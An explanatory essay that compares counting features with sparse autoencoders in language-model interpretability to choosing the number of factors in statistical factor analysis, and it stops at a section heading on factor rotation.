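# How many features does a model have, and is that question well posed?

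## What does it mean to count a model's features?

In neural network research, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as being in Arabic or mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, treats features as its basic units. Its best-known tool for finding them in language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that reconstructs the model's internal state from a few components at a time. Each component is called a latent and may or may not correspond to a feature. The full set of latents is called a dictionary.

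The researcher chooses the number of latents before training. Published dictionaries for language models have from 512 to more than 33 million latents, so we can't infer the number of features from the size of a dictionary. Statisticians have faced a similar problem for a century. In factor analysis, they explain the correlations among many measurements with a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors, and they have to decide how many factors to keep.

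### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, the model's state at a given token is a list of d numbers, called its activations, where d is usually a few thousand. This list is a vector, or a point in d-dimensional space.

The simplest count would treat each coordinate as a feature. In some layers a coordinate is the output of a single neuron, but only a few neurons respond to one recognisable thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

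Coordinates mean even less in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer (the standard design for language models) adds its output. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain why with word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. If all the embeddings are multiplied by an invertible matrix, and the weights that take them as input are adjusted to undo the multiplication, the coordinates change but the model computes exactly what it did before.

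Many researchers therefore look for directions in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction, and that the length of the activation vector along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts have such directions, from a strong version, in which all concepts do. The weak version has good support, because researchers can often detect a concept by projecting activations onto one direction, and can change the model's behaviour by adding that direction to the activations. The strong version has a growing list of counterexamples, including features that spread over several dimensions.

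### More features than dimensions

If feature directions had to be perpendicular, a model with d dimensions could have at most d features. The superposition hypothesis holds that models store many more features than they have dimensions by giving the features directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with three colours in two dimensions. Red, green and blue are three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and any other colour is represented by adding them in the right amounts. Equal amounts of all three arrows cancel out, so a dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) is represented by the same point as a salmon pink with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3). If no colour may mix more than two of the three, each point represents exactly one colour, but salmon and white are excluded because they use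 all three.

Packing works when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension d, so a high-dimensional space has room for a great many features. The number that can be active together is more tightly limited. For dictionaries with well-spread directions, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a simple network can almost always recover which features are active if their expected number is at most on the order of d / log n, where n is the total number of features.

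The number of features a network represents can depend on how often those features occur in its data. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

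Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Barez and colleagues cite work in which such neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Bricken and colleagues use a small calculation to explain how. In it, one neuron either fires or doesn't, and four mutually exclusive features each call for a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favors the polysemantic neuron. One therefore can't infer from polysemantic neurons that a model has more features than neurons, or how many more it has.

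### How a sparse autoencoder works

The researcher first runs the model on a large body of text and saves the activation vectors from one place in the network; Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion. The SAE then handles each vector x in two steps. In the baseline form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, start from, the encoder computes

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

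where E is a matrix with n rows, one per latent, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result z lists how active each of the n latents is. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

x̂ = Dz + b

Each column of D is a direction in activation space, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of directions plus an offset. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this quantity small:

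loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by a weight λ, which the researcher picks. It pushes most latents to zero on any given input. Ideally one would penalise the number of active latents, written L0, but L0 changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. With the summed penalty, the SAE could shrink every activation and lengthen the columns of D to compensate, which lowers the penalty without making anything sparser. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of the columns or by including that length in the penalty.

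The penalty also reduces the activations of latents that should be strongly active. Gao and colleagues avoid this with the TopK activation function, which keeps the k largest latent activations on each input and sets the others to zero. The loss is then just the reconstruction error. TopK also lets the researcher set L0 directly, so the researcher chooses both how many latents exist and how many may be active at once.

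An SAE is a deliberately limited method. Finding the sparsest combination exactly is computationally intractable in general, and Bricken and colleagues also worried that stronger algorithms might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

Some latents stop activating altogether during training. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and called a latent dead if it did not activate over 10 million tokens. About 2% were dead in the dictionary of 1 million latents, 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million. These numbers don't show that the model ran out of features, because the number of live latents still rose from about 1 million to 2.7 million to 12 million, with no sign of levelling off. The share of dead latents also depends heavily on technique. Gao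 and colleagues saw up to 90% without countermeasures, but reduced it to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million by initializing the encoder differently and adding a loss term that reactivates dead latents.

### Width is a setting

The number of latents n is the dictionary's width. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, write it as R times d, where the researcher chooses R. Setting the width this way is still common. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, R is usually 16, but it is 64 for some wider dictionaries meant to catch finer detail. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses SAEs of the same two widths, 16k and 262k, for five Gemma 3 models ranging from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse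 Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of two widths on one small model.

| Source | Model | Widths |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer with 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small and GPT-4 | 2,048 to 16 million |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576; 4,194,304; 33,554,432 |
| *Beyond a Bag of Features* | Gemma 3, five sizes | 16k; 262k |
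| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 32K to 128K |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 16K; 65K |

The first row is the most telling, since the model there is tiny and stays the same while the width grows 256-fold.

Reconstruction error alone can't determine the right dictionary width, because it tends to fall as the dictionary gets wider, whether or not the new latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input can assign a latent to every point in the space. This SAE reconstructs its inputs perfectly but has no structure.

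### The factor model and the dictionary model

The standard equation of factor analysis is

x = Λf + e

Suppose x holds one pupil's marks in p school subjects. Then f holds the pupil's scores on m factors, perhaps verbal and mathematical ability, and Λ is a table of loadings that say how much each factor contributes to each subject. The last term, e, is whatever is peculiar to each subject. Leave out the offset, and the dictionary model has nearly the same form:

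x ≈ Dz

D corresponds to Λ, and z to f. In both cases, the analyst observes only x and has to choose the number of columns in D or Λ.

Factor analysts use fewer factors than measured variables, whereas an SAE normally has more latents than the activation vector has dimensions. This difference matters because data can contradict the claim that a small number of factors is enough. If the factors are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the covariance matrix of the marks must equal ΛΛᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is diagonal, so the factors have to account for every correlation between subjects. An SAE's error should be small, but it can be correlated across dimensions.

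Factor analysis and SAEs also differ in what is sparse. Factor analysts usually look for sparse loadings, so that each school subject depends on few factors, partly because the basic model lets them rotate the factors without changing the fit. Every pupil still has a score on every factor. In an SAE, the activations z are sparse, so each input uses a handful of latents, though a latent's direction may involve all d coordinates.

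### Latents, features and nameable concepts

"The number of features" can refer to the latents in a dictionary, the features the model uses, or the concepts a person could name after inspecting the model. Only the number of latents is known, because whoever trains the dictionary chooses it.

Cunningham and colleagues use separate notation for latents and features. They assume that the activations come from some unknown set of true features, and they want a dictionary in which every true feature has a close match among the latents. A dictionary could meet that aim and still contain surplus latents, so even complete success would show only that the dictionary was large enough.

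Their own results show that latents don't always match nameable concepts one to one. They found three separate latents for apostrophes, active in different contexts, such as contractions ending in "'ll" and in "'t". These could be counted as one feature or three. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Lewis Smith, 2024) gives a clearer example, in which a model represents coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape. A dictionary with enough latents may learn one for each combination, such as red circle or blue square, giving nine latents for six features.

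A model may also use features that nobody can name. Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, suggests something like a loop counter in a program, which has a clear job in the computation but matches nothing in the text. Conversely, a model's behavior may reflect knowledge that people can name but for which the model has no feature. A chess-playing network can move its knights correctly without any component that represents the rule, which may be implicit in many small circuits. Smith takes this idea of tacit representation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

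### What counts as a feature

Part of the confusion comes from the word "feature", which researchers use in several senses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the vehicle, a component inside the model, from its content, a property of the input such as positive sentiment, and notes that researchers call both features. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the term applied to neurons, linear directions and circuit nodes. Templeton and colleagues use it for the latents of an SAE, and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) adopts this as its technical definition. In that sense, the number of features is the width of the SAE.

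Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and were not fully satisfied with any of them. If any function of the input is a feature, the number of features is unlimited, and "cat plus car" counts as much as "cat". If a feature must be a concept that humans understand, the count depends on what humans understand, and it leaves out anything a protein-folding model may have learned that chemists don't yet know. In their working definition, a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They concede that this is slightly circular. The definition also makes the count for one model depend on the behaviour of a larger one that may not exist.

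Barez and colleagues require less. They define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. Researchers can test this, but as Barez and colleagues acknowledge, the definition doesn't give one feature per concept. For example, researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but other structures for refusal may also exist.

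Smith doubts two stronger claims that much of this work takes for granted: that all or nearly all the features a model uses are linear directions, and that each direction has a single meaning a person could understand. If both were true, a long enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely, and one could check it for safety entry by entry. But even "dog" may not be a simple concept, since it includes narrower ones such as "greyhound", and it isn't clear that the world divides into simple concepts at all.

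A reader objected in the comments on the post that existing techniques can't tell whether the strong linear claim holds for features that humans can't interpret. Smith accepted that the two claims are independent, but argued that the linear one can still fail a test, for instance if someone finds a mechanism that directions describe badly. Smith also reasoned that if there is a true set of features to count, a wide enough and well-tuned SAE should converge on it, perhaps with a visible change in the scaling curves, but knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. In a later review, Smith judged the post too cautious and said its title should have called the hypothesis wrong.

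If only the weak linear claim holds, we can still count directions, but the total covers just the part of the model that directions describe.

### Hadamard's three conditions

Early in the twentieth century, the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard defined a well-posed problem as one whose solution exists, is unique, and changes continuously with the data, so that a small measurement error can't produce a very different answer. Because a count is a whole number, the last condition means that a small enough change in the data doesn't change the count.

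A question can meet the first two conditions and fail the third. The rank of a matrix, the number of independent directions among its columns, always exists and is unique. But adding even slight random noise to each entry of a thousand-by-thousand matrix of rank three will almost certainly raise its rank to a thousand. To recover the original rank, statisticians must decide how much variation to treat as noise.

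Existence requires that the model's activations are built from a definite set of features. Uniqueness requires that no other set explains the same activations equally well, except sets that differ only in order, sign or scale. Stability requires that the count stay roughly the same when a researcher retrains the dictionary from a different random start, samples slightly different text, or makes the dictionary slightly wider.

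## How do statisticians choose the number of factors?

Factor analysts use stopping rules to help decide how many factors to keep. These rules are criteria for when another factor would only describe noise. The best-known ones were introduced between 1940 and 1978. They often give different numbers for the same data, partly because they treat noise differently and serve different purposes.

Most of the older rules use eigenvalues. An analyst rescales each of p questionnaire items to have variance 1, then finds the weighted sum of the items with the largest variance, using weights whose squares add up to 1. That variance is the first eigenvalue of the table of correlations. Each later eigenvalue is the largest variance of any such sum that is uncorrelated with all the earlier sums. For example, two items that correlate at 0.6 have eigenvalues of 1.6 and 0.4. The p eigenvalues add up to p,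 so they average 1, and a few large ones suggest that a few factors lie behind many of the items.

### Kaiser's rule and the scree test

In 1960 Henry Kaiser proposed keeping as many factors as there are eigenvalues above 1. The usual argument is that a factor with a smaller eigenvalue summarises less variance than a single item does. Kaiser also built on Louis Guttman's 1954 proof that if m factors fully explain the correlations in a whole population, at most m eigenvalues exceed 1. Applied to a whole population, Kaiser's rule therefore gives a lower bound on the number of factors.

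In a sample, Kaiser's rule gives no such guarantee. The eigenvalues average 1, so at least one must exceed 1 unless every correlation is exactly zero. Applying the rule to pure noise therefore yields factors. For p unrelated items and n people, the largest eigenvalue is close to (1 + √(p/n))². With 25 items and 750 people, the largest would be about 1.4, and around a dozen of the 25 eigenvalues would exceed 1.

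In *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion*, Braeken and van Assen use this sampling theory to correct the rule. Their threshold for the first eigenvalue is the value just given, and they adjust the later thresholds for the variance that earlier factors explain. But no threshold may fall below 1, so the corrected rule still misses weak factors.

Kaiser's rule can keep fewer factors than other methods, although it has a reputation for keeping too many. In *Factor analysis validates the internal structure of the Cerebellar Neuropsychiatric Rating Scale*, the rule gave five factors, while parallel analysis, described below, gave seven. The fifth eigenvalue was 1.008, and if it had been 0.009 lower, Kaiser's rule would have given four factors.

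Raymond Cattell's 1966 scree test uses a plot instead of the fixed threshold. The analyst plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, looks for the bend where the steep drop levels off, and keeps the factors before the bend. (Scree is the loose rock at the foot of a cliff.) The test works well when a few strong factors stand out from many weak ones. When the curve bends gradually or twice, analysts can disagree about how many factors to keep.

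*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) shows how far the rules can diverge. For 103 candidate items, Kaiser's rule gave eight factors and parallel analysis gave six, while the scree plot bent after the second factor, where the eigenvalues fell from 7.58 to 2.57. The researchers kept two factors, then dropped 88 items because they loaded weakly or on both factors. The remaining 15 items fit two factors well, but the researchers had selected them to do so, so the good fit is poor evidence that two was the right number.

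### Parallel analysis

John Horn's parallel analysis, introduced in 1965, estimates thresholds from random data instead of assuming one. The analyst generates many random datasets with the same number of people and items as the real data but no underlying correlations, and computes the eigenvalues of each. The threshold for the first factor is the average of the largest eigenvalues of the random datasets, or their 95th percentile in a stricter version. The threshold for the second factor comes from the second-largest eigenvalues, and so on. The analyst keeps factors in order and stops before the first one whose real eigenvalue does not exceed its threshold.

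In *Adaptation and Validation of the Chinese Version of the Digital Self-Efficacy Scale*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied the 95th-percentile version to 25 questions about students' confidence with digital tasks. They randomly split their 1,502 first-year students and used 750 of them for this step.

| Factor | Eigenvalue | Random threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.97 | 0.40 | Keep |
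| 2 | 1.51 | 0.31 | Keep |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.27 | Keep |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.23 | Keep |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Stop |

The rule keeps four factors. All the thresholds are below 1, which implies that Hu and colleagues used a variant that counts only the variance that items share. Kaiser's cut-off of 1 would keep two factors from the same eigenvalues, although Kaiser meant it for total variance.

The fourth factor passes with an eigenvalue about one-fortieth the size of the first. Whether such a small factor passes depends heavily on the sample size. Random correlations shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of people, so four times as many students would cut the fifth threshold from 0.20 to about 0.10. Parallel analysis would then keep five factors if the fifth eigenvalue stayed near 0.15, though it might not, since part of it is also noise. The method estimates how many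 factors can be distinguished from noise in a given sample, and that number can grow with the sample size.

The scale's designers had written the questions to cover five areas, such as safety and problem-solving, but the four factors were hard to match to those areas. Questions about finding information and about communicating mostly loaded on the same factor, and some questions loaded on two or three factors at once. Hu and colleagues therefore compared seven models on the other 752 students. When both models let questions load on several factors, five factors fit better than four. A bifactor model, in which one general factor affects every question and five narrower ones affect particular areas, fit best.

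That makes six factors, but the general one accounted for about 80% of the variance the questions shared, and Hu and colleagues recommend reporting mainly a single total score. The six-factor model is also the most flexible of the seven, and they warn against accepting a bifactor model on fit alone. A statistician could defend one, four, five or six factors for this questionnaire.

Parallel analysis has a known flaw that can make it reject smaller factors just because the first factor is very strong. It compares every eigenvalue from the real data with eigenvalues from data that contain no factors, which makes sense only for the first factor. In the variant that uses total variance, the eigenvalues of 25 items add up to 25. If the first is 15, the other 24 average only 0.42, yet the method still compares them with random thresholds that start above 1.

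The Next Eigenvalue Sufficiency Test (NEST), described in *A Comparison of the Next Eigenvalue Sufficiency Test to Other Stopping Rules* (Caron, 2025), avoids the problem. It starts like parallel analysis, but after accepting k factors it simulates data that contain those k factors. It accepts another factor only if the next eigenvalue of the real data exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

### Rules that look at what the factors leave over

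Wayne Velicer's minimum average partial test (MAP), from 1976, examines the correlations that remain after the analyst removes factors. The analyst subtracts the first component, which is the weighted sum with the largest variance, recomputes the correlations among the items, and averages their squares. The analyst then repeats the calculation with two components removed, then three, and so on.

The average falls as long as each component removes variance that many items share. It rises once a component mainly removes variance belonging to one or two items, because those items then have little variance left and small leftover relationships become larger correlations. MAP keeps the number of components at which the average is lowest. It tends to miss factors that only a few items measure, or that the items measure weakly.

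Likelihood tests, which Derrick Lawley introduced in 1940, compare the whole observed covariance matrix with the closest one that m factors can produce. The size of the gap, multiplied by the number of people minus one, gives a test statistic. If m factors are enough, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution with

((p − m)² − (p + m)) / 2

degrees of freedom, and its average value equals that number. The analyst starts with no factors and adds one at a time until the statistic is no longer significantly too large.

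For the four-factor model of the digital self-efficacy scale, the formula gives 206 degrees of freedom. The statistic was 557.6, so the test rejects four factors as too few. Since the statistic grows with the number of people, the test will reject any model that isn't exactly right if the sample is large enough.

For this reason many researchers prefer the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which estimates the misfit per degree of freedom in the population. By convention, a value below 0.05 indicates a close fit. The four-factor model had an RMSEA of 0.048, so it meets this criterion despite failing the other one on the same data.

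The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) balance fit against complexity. Both have the form

−2 ln L + a·q

where L is the likelihood, a measure of how probable the model makes the data, and q is the number of free parameters. AIC sets a to 2. BIC sets it to the natural logarithm of the sample size, which is a heavier penalty for any sample of eight or more. The analyst picks the model with the lowest total.

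*Choosing the Optimal Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (Preacher, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) shows how much this penalty matters. The paper fits factor models to 212 high school students' answers to 30 questions about personal values. Moving from three factors to four adds 27 parameters and lowers −2 ln L by about 96. AIC adds a penalty of 54 for the new parameters, so the four-factor model scores better, but BIC adds about 145, which favors the three-factor model. Overall, BIC selects three factors for these data and AIC selects eight.

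### How often the rules recover a known number

Researchers test a rule by inventing a factor structure, drawing artificial samples from it and counting how often the rule recovers the true number of factors. Pearson, Mundfrom and Piccone tested rules this way in *A Comparison of Ten Methods for Determining the Number of Factors* and found that the shared-variance form of parallel analysis was the most accurate. Simple eigenvalue rules did poorly, and AIC tended to give either the right number or one too many.

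Caron's 2025 comparison used 24 variables with one to eight factors, loadings from 0.40 to 0.80, factor correlations of up to 0.30, and samples of 120, 240 or 480. Each of the 360 combinations had 1,000 runs. With one or two factors, parallel analysis, NEST, and Braeken and van Assen's corrected Kaiser rule were right nearly every time. Sequential chi-square tests were right in about 80% of runs and tended to keep too many factors. The Hull method, a calculated version of the scree test that uses model fit, was also right in about 80% of runs but tended to keep too few.

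With six or eight factors, NEST and parallel analysis were still the best overall, but both often failed when loadings were below 0.50 and samples were smaller than 240, because the factors Caron had put in the data were hard to tell from noise. For example, eight uncorrelated factors with three variables each and loadings of 0.40 have eigenvalues of 1 + 2 × 0.16 = 1.32 in the population, while the largest eigenvalue from 24 unrelated variables in a sample of 120 is about 2.1.

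The ranking of the methods changes with the type of factor structure. Caron (2026), in *A comparison of dimensionality assessment methods in factor analysis*, ran 432 conditions 100 times each, including bifactor conditions, in which a general factor lies behind every item. Almost every rule, including parallel analysis, did very badly in the bifactor conditions. The exception was a method that fits each model to half the sample and picks the number of factors that best predicts the other half. Because the best model for the digital self-efficacy scale was also a bifactor model, the four factors that parallel analysis found for that scale deserve less trust than they would elsewhere.

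Exploratory graph analysis, which treats the items as a network and counts the clusters, did best overall in that comparison. Caron attributes this to the simulated data, in which no item loaded on more than one of the narrower factors. This is seldom true of real questionnaires.

Kılıç (2026), in *Factor Retention in Ordinal Data Under Local Item Dependence*, studied another common departure from the textbook model, in which some items correlate more than their shared factor can explain. Two questions with nearly the same wording would do this. Across 450,000 simulated datasets, dependent pairs led parallel analysis to keep too many factors. When the dependence affected whole groups of items, MAP gave the right number 99% of the time, but only because its errors cancelled out. A rule can therefore score well in a simulation without finding the structure.

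Results are more encouraging for answers on rating scales. Lee and Cham found in *Comparing Accuracy of Parallel Analysis and Fit Statistics* that parallel analysis and RMSEA both did well in most conditions. Large factor models matter most for any comparison with neural networks, but they have been studied less. *Evaluating Factor Retention in Large Factor Analysis Models* (*Educational and Psychological Measurement*, June 2026) compares 15 methods for choosing the number of factors in these models and describes the choice as especially difficult at that scale.

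Accuracy in a simulation also depends on how realistic the invented population is. Bollmann, Heene and colleagues (2015), in *What can the Real World do for simulation studies*, point out that simulated data usually come from simple factor models that hold exactly, so they used results from analyses of large real datasets as their populations. Machine learning doesn't remove the difficulty. Guo and Qin (2026), in *Factor retention in exploratory factor analysis based on LSTM*, trained a neural network that chose the right number of factors 84.7% of the time, but such a network needs training examples whose number of factors is already known.

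*How many factors to retain in exploratory factor analysis* (2025), a review of recent simulations, recommends different rules for different kinds of data.

### When researchers overrule the rules

Researchers may keep a different number of factors even when the rules agree. In *Psychometric properties of the Amharic version of the Infant-Toddler Home Observation*, Mehari and Mulugeta (2026) adapted a scale that measures how well a home supports a young child's development. They analysed 43 items for 229 families. Kaiser's rule, the scree plot and parallel analysis all gave twelve factors, but the researchers kept six.

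Their reason was a convention that a factor needs at least three items. Two items give only one correlation, which can't determine two separate loadings unless the factor is also related to something else in the model. Three items give three correlations, enough to determine three loadings. Applying the convention left six factors and 28 items, and the factors matched the six subscales of the original instrument.

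The match is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the other six factors were noise. A factor with two items may be real but have too few questions about it. Mehari and Mulugeta tested only the six-factor version on the other half of their sample. Six is the number of factors in their final scale, which has 22 of the original 45 items.

Other researchers apply the same convention differently. *Structural validation of a brief, multidimensional measure of psychological flexibility and inflexibility* reports two factors from MAP, three from the scree plot and five from parallel analysis. The researchers chose three. They rejected the five-factor solution because three of its factors had only two items each, and the two-factor solution because many items had little in common with either factor. In *Structural Validity and Internal Consistency of the Professional Nurse Self-Assessment A-Scale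 (II)*, parallel analysis gave four factors, but the researchers chose five for theoretical reasons and accepted that two of them had only two items each.

| Study | Numbers the rules gave | Number kept |
|---|---|---|
| *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* | Scree 2, parallel analysis 6, Kaiser 8 | 2 |
| *Structural validation of a brief, multidimensional measure of psychological flexibility and inflexibility* | MAP 2, scree 3, parallel analysis 5 | 3 |
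| *Structural Validity and Internal Consistency of the Professional Nurse Self-Assessment A-Scale (II)* | Parallel analysis 4 | 5 |
| Hu and colleagues | Parallel analysis 4 | 6 (one general, five narrower) |
| Mehari and Mulugeta | Kaiser, scree and parallel analysis 12 | 6 |

A majority vote is one way to reduce this freedom. The software package *semanticfa* (2026) computes up to five criteria and reports the number of factors that most of them support, or the smaller number if there is a tie. Its documentation warns that the criteria aren't independent. If several of them use the same eigenvalues, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent criteria would be.

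### Too few factors and too many

Keeping too few factors, or underextraction, merges separate factors. If verbal and mathematical ability both affect pupils' marks but the analyst keeps one factor, its loadings will mix the two, and a pupil strong in one and weak in the other will look average. Keeping too many, or overextraction, can produce factor splitting. The verbal factor might split into one for reading tests and another for spelling tests, each with only a few strong loadings. Brian O'Connor, whose 2000 article supplied widely used programs for parallel analysis and MAP, warned that researchers may then attach importance to trivial factors.

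In 1996, James Wood, Douglas Tataryn and Richard Gorsuch used artificial data to compare the effects of extracting too few factors and too many. Extracting too few put considerable error into the loadings of the factors that remained. When too many were extracted, the loadings of the true factors usually had much less error, although factors could still split.

In 1992, Joseph Fava and Wayne Velicer tested how much people's factor scores degraded as they extracted surplus factors. The scores degraded little when items had high loadings, but much more when loadings were low and samples were small. With strong data, keeping one factor too many is therefore less harmful than keeping one too few.

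Splitting a factor is sometimes justified. Reading and spelling, for example, may be separate skills that correlate strongly. Then one factor and two factors are both reasonable descriptions at different levels of detail, as with the feature splitting that interpretability researchers see in larger dictionaries.

### The approximately correct number and the most replicable one

Simulations count any departure from the true number of factors as an error. Preacher and colleagues doubt that real data have a true number and write that "the problem as it is usually stated is ill posed". They follow the psychometricians Robert Cudeck, Susan Henly and Robert MacCallum, who regard all factor models as approximations. Items rarely depend on factors in an exactly linear way, loadings are rarely the same for everyone, and a fully accurate model would probably be infinitely complex.

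Even if the factor model were exactly right, the true number of factors might be of little use. Cattell thought it would be much larger than the number of variables, and Lloyd Humphreys argued in 1964 that it was likely infinite. Cattell therefore told analysts to look for the number of factors worth keeping. Others think the true number is finite but that no finite sample can reveal it.

Preacher and colleagues propose two questions that have usable answers: which number of factors is approximately correct, and which is most replicable. With the approximately correct number, a model fits the population reasonably well, removing a factor makes the fit substantially worse, and adding one hardly improves it. The most replicable number gives the model that, with all its estimates held fixed, best predicts a new sample from the same population.

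The answers differ because a model's error on new data has two main parts. One is the gap between the population and the best model with m factors, which shrinks as m grows. The other comes from estimating the loadings with limited data, and it grows with m because there are more loadings to estimate. In a small sample, a model that leaves out a real factor can therefore predict better than one that includes it. As the sample grows, the estimates improve and smaller factors become worth including.

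To test this, Preacher and colleagues simulated 12,000 populations with one to five major factors and a number of minor ones, so that no model with only the major factors was exactly right. They drew samples of 100 to 3,000 people. In samples of 100, the most replicable number of factors was usually close to the number of major factors. In samples of 3,000 it was higher, sometimes much higher. The most replicable number is therefore defined only for a given sample size, unlike the approximately correct number, which is a property of the population.

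AIC was best at finding the most replicable number of factors. The best rule for finding the approximately correct number was to choose the smallest model whose 90% confidence interval for RMSEA reached below 0.05. This second test was rather favourable to RMSEA, because Preacher and colleagues had built every population so that the model with the right number of major factors had an RMSEA of exactly 0.05, the rule's cut-off.

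Preacher and colleagues found the same divergence in the values questionnaire. They conclude that three factors, the number its designers intended, is approximately correct. BIC also selects three, but the RMSEA rule strictly gives four, because the lower end of the interval is 0.051 at three factors and 0.044 at four. When they tested each model on 213 other students, the seven-factor model predicted best, close to the eight factors that AIC selects. If the two goals conflict, they recommend the more replicable model, provided that it fits acceptably and a person can still interpret its factors.

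A rule that finds the right number of factors on average can still give an unreliable solution. *An Evaluation of the Replicable Factor Analytic Solutions Algorithm for Variable Selection* tested a procedure that rates solutions by how consistently they replicate. For four strongly correlated factors with ten items each, the version that used parallel analysis had a replicability rating of only 53% with 500 people and 68% with 1,000.

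In *Bi-Cross-Validation for Factor Analysis*, Owen and Wang (2016) pursue a third goal, recovering the part of the data that the factors produce. Their method holds out a random block of rows and columns, predicts it from the rest, and picks the number of factors with the smallest error. They distinguish factors too weak to detect from detectable factors that are too weak to improve the estimate. An analyst with this goal should leave out the second kind even when the evidence for them is good.

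### Three, five, six or sixteen personality factors

Personality psychologists have disagreed about the number of factors for more than seventy years. Cattell began with several thousand English words for traits, condensed them into a few dozen groups, and in 1949 published a questionnaire that measured 16 factors. In 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal analysed ratings from eight samples using Cattell's groups of traits and found only five factors that kept recurring. Versions of these became known as the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness.

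Hans Eysenck defended three factors, which he called extraversion, neuroticism and psychoticism. Psychoticism is a tendency to be cold, impulsive and hostile. He regarded agreeableness and conscientiousness as narrower traits, and counted low levels of them as part of psychoticism. His 1991 article on the dispute was titled *Dimensions of Personality: 16, 5, or 3?* In 2004 Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and colleagues argued for six factors after comparing studies of trait adjectives in seven languages. The additional factor they found, honesty-humility, contrasts sincere and modest people with sly and greedy ones.

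Better stopping rules alone couldn't have ended this dispute, because the researchers weren't all analysing the same variables. A list with few words for honesty can't produce a strong honesty factor, however many people rate themselves on it. The number of factors depends on both the items and the population, and Ashton and Lee's case for a sixth factor rests largely on using a wider set of words.

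The researchers were also counting at different levels. Cattell allowed his 16 factors to correlate and then factor-analysed the factors themselves, which gave a few broader factors that partly resemble the Big Five. Two researchers can agree about the data and still report different numbers if one counts the broad factors and the other counts the narrow ones.

Lewis Goldberg turned this observation into a method in a 2006 article, *Doing It All Bass-Ackwards*. The analyst extracts one component from the items, then separately two, three, four and so on, rotating each solution to make it easier to interpret. The analyst scores everyone in the sample on every component of every solution, correlates the scores from each solution with those from the next, and draws a diagram of the strong correlations. Goldberg stops when a solution includes a component on which no item has its highest loading.

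When components are uncorrelated, the squared correlations between one component and all the components in the next solution add up to 1. So a component that carries over unchanged has one correlation near 1, and one that splits evenly in two has a correlation of about 0.71 with each part.

Kristian Markon, Robert Krueger and David Watson published an analysis of this kind in 2005, using combined data from many personality inventories. Their three-factor solution resembled Eysenck's, with negative emotion, positive emotion and disinhibition. At four factors, disinhibition split into a disagreeable part and an unconscientious part, which is close to what Eysenck had claimed about psychoticism. At five, positive emotion split into extraversion and openness, giving the Big Five.

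This largely reconciles three factors with five, since the five-factor solution mostly subdivides the three-factor one. But it doesn't show which level is basic, and Goldberg's stopping point is lenient enough to allow many narrow components. The diagrams don't always form a tree, because a component can be related to several components in the level above. The rearrangements between levels also depend on rotation, since the first three unrotated components are the same whether the analyst extracts three or five.

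## Why can factors be rotated, and what fixes them?

Two analysts who agree on the number of factors can still report different factors. When there are two or more factors, infinitely many sets fit the same data equally well, and a rotation turns any set into any other. Statisticians call this rotational indeterminacy.

### Rotation leaves the fit unchanged

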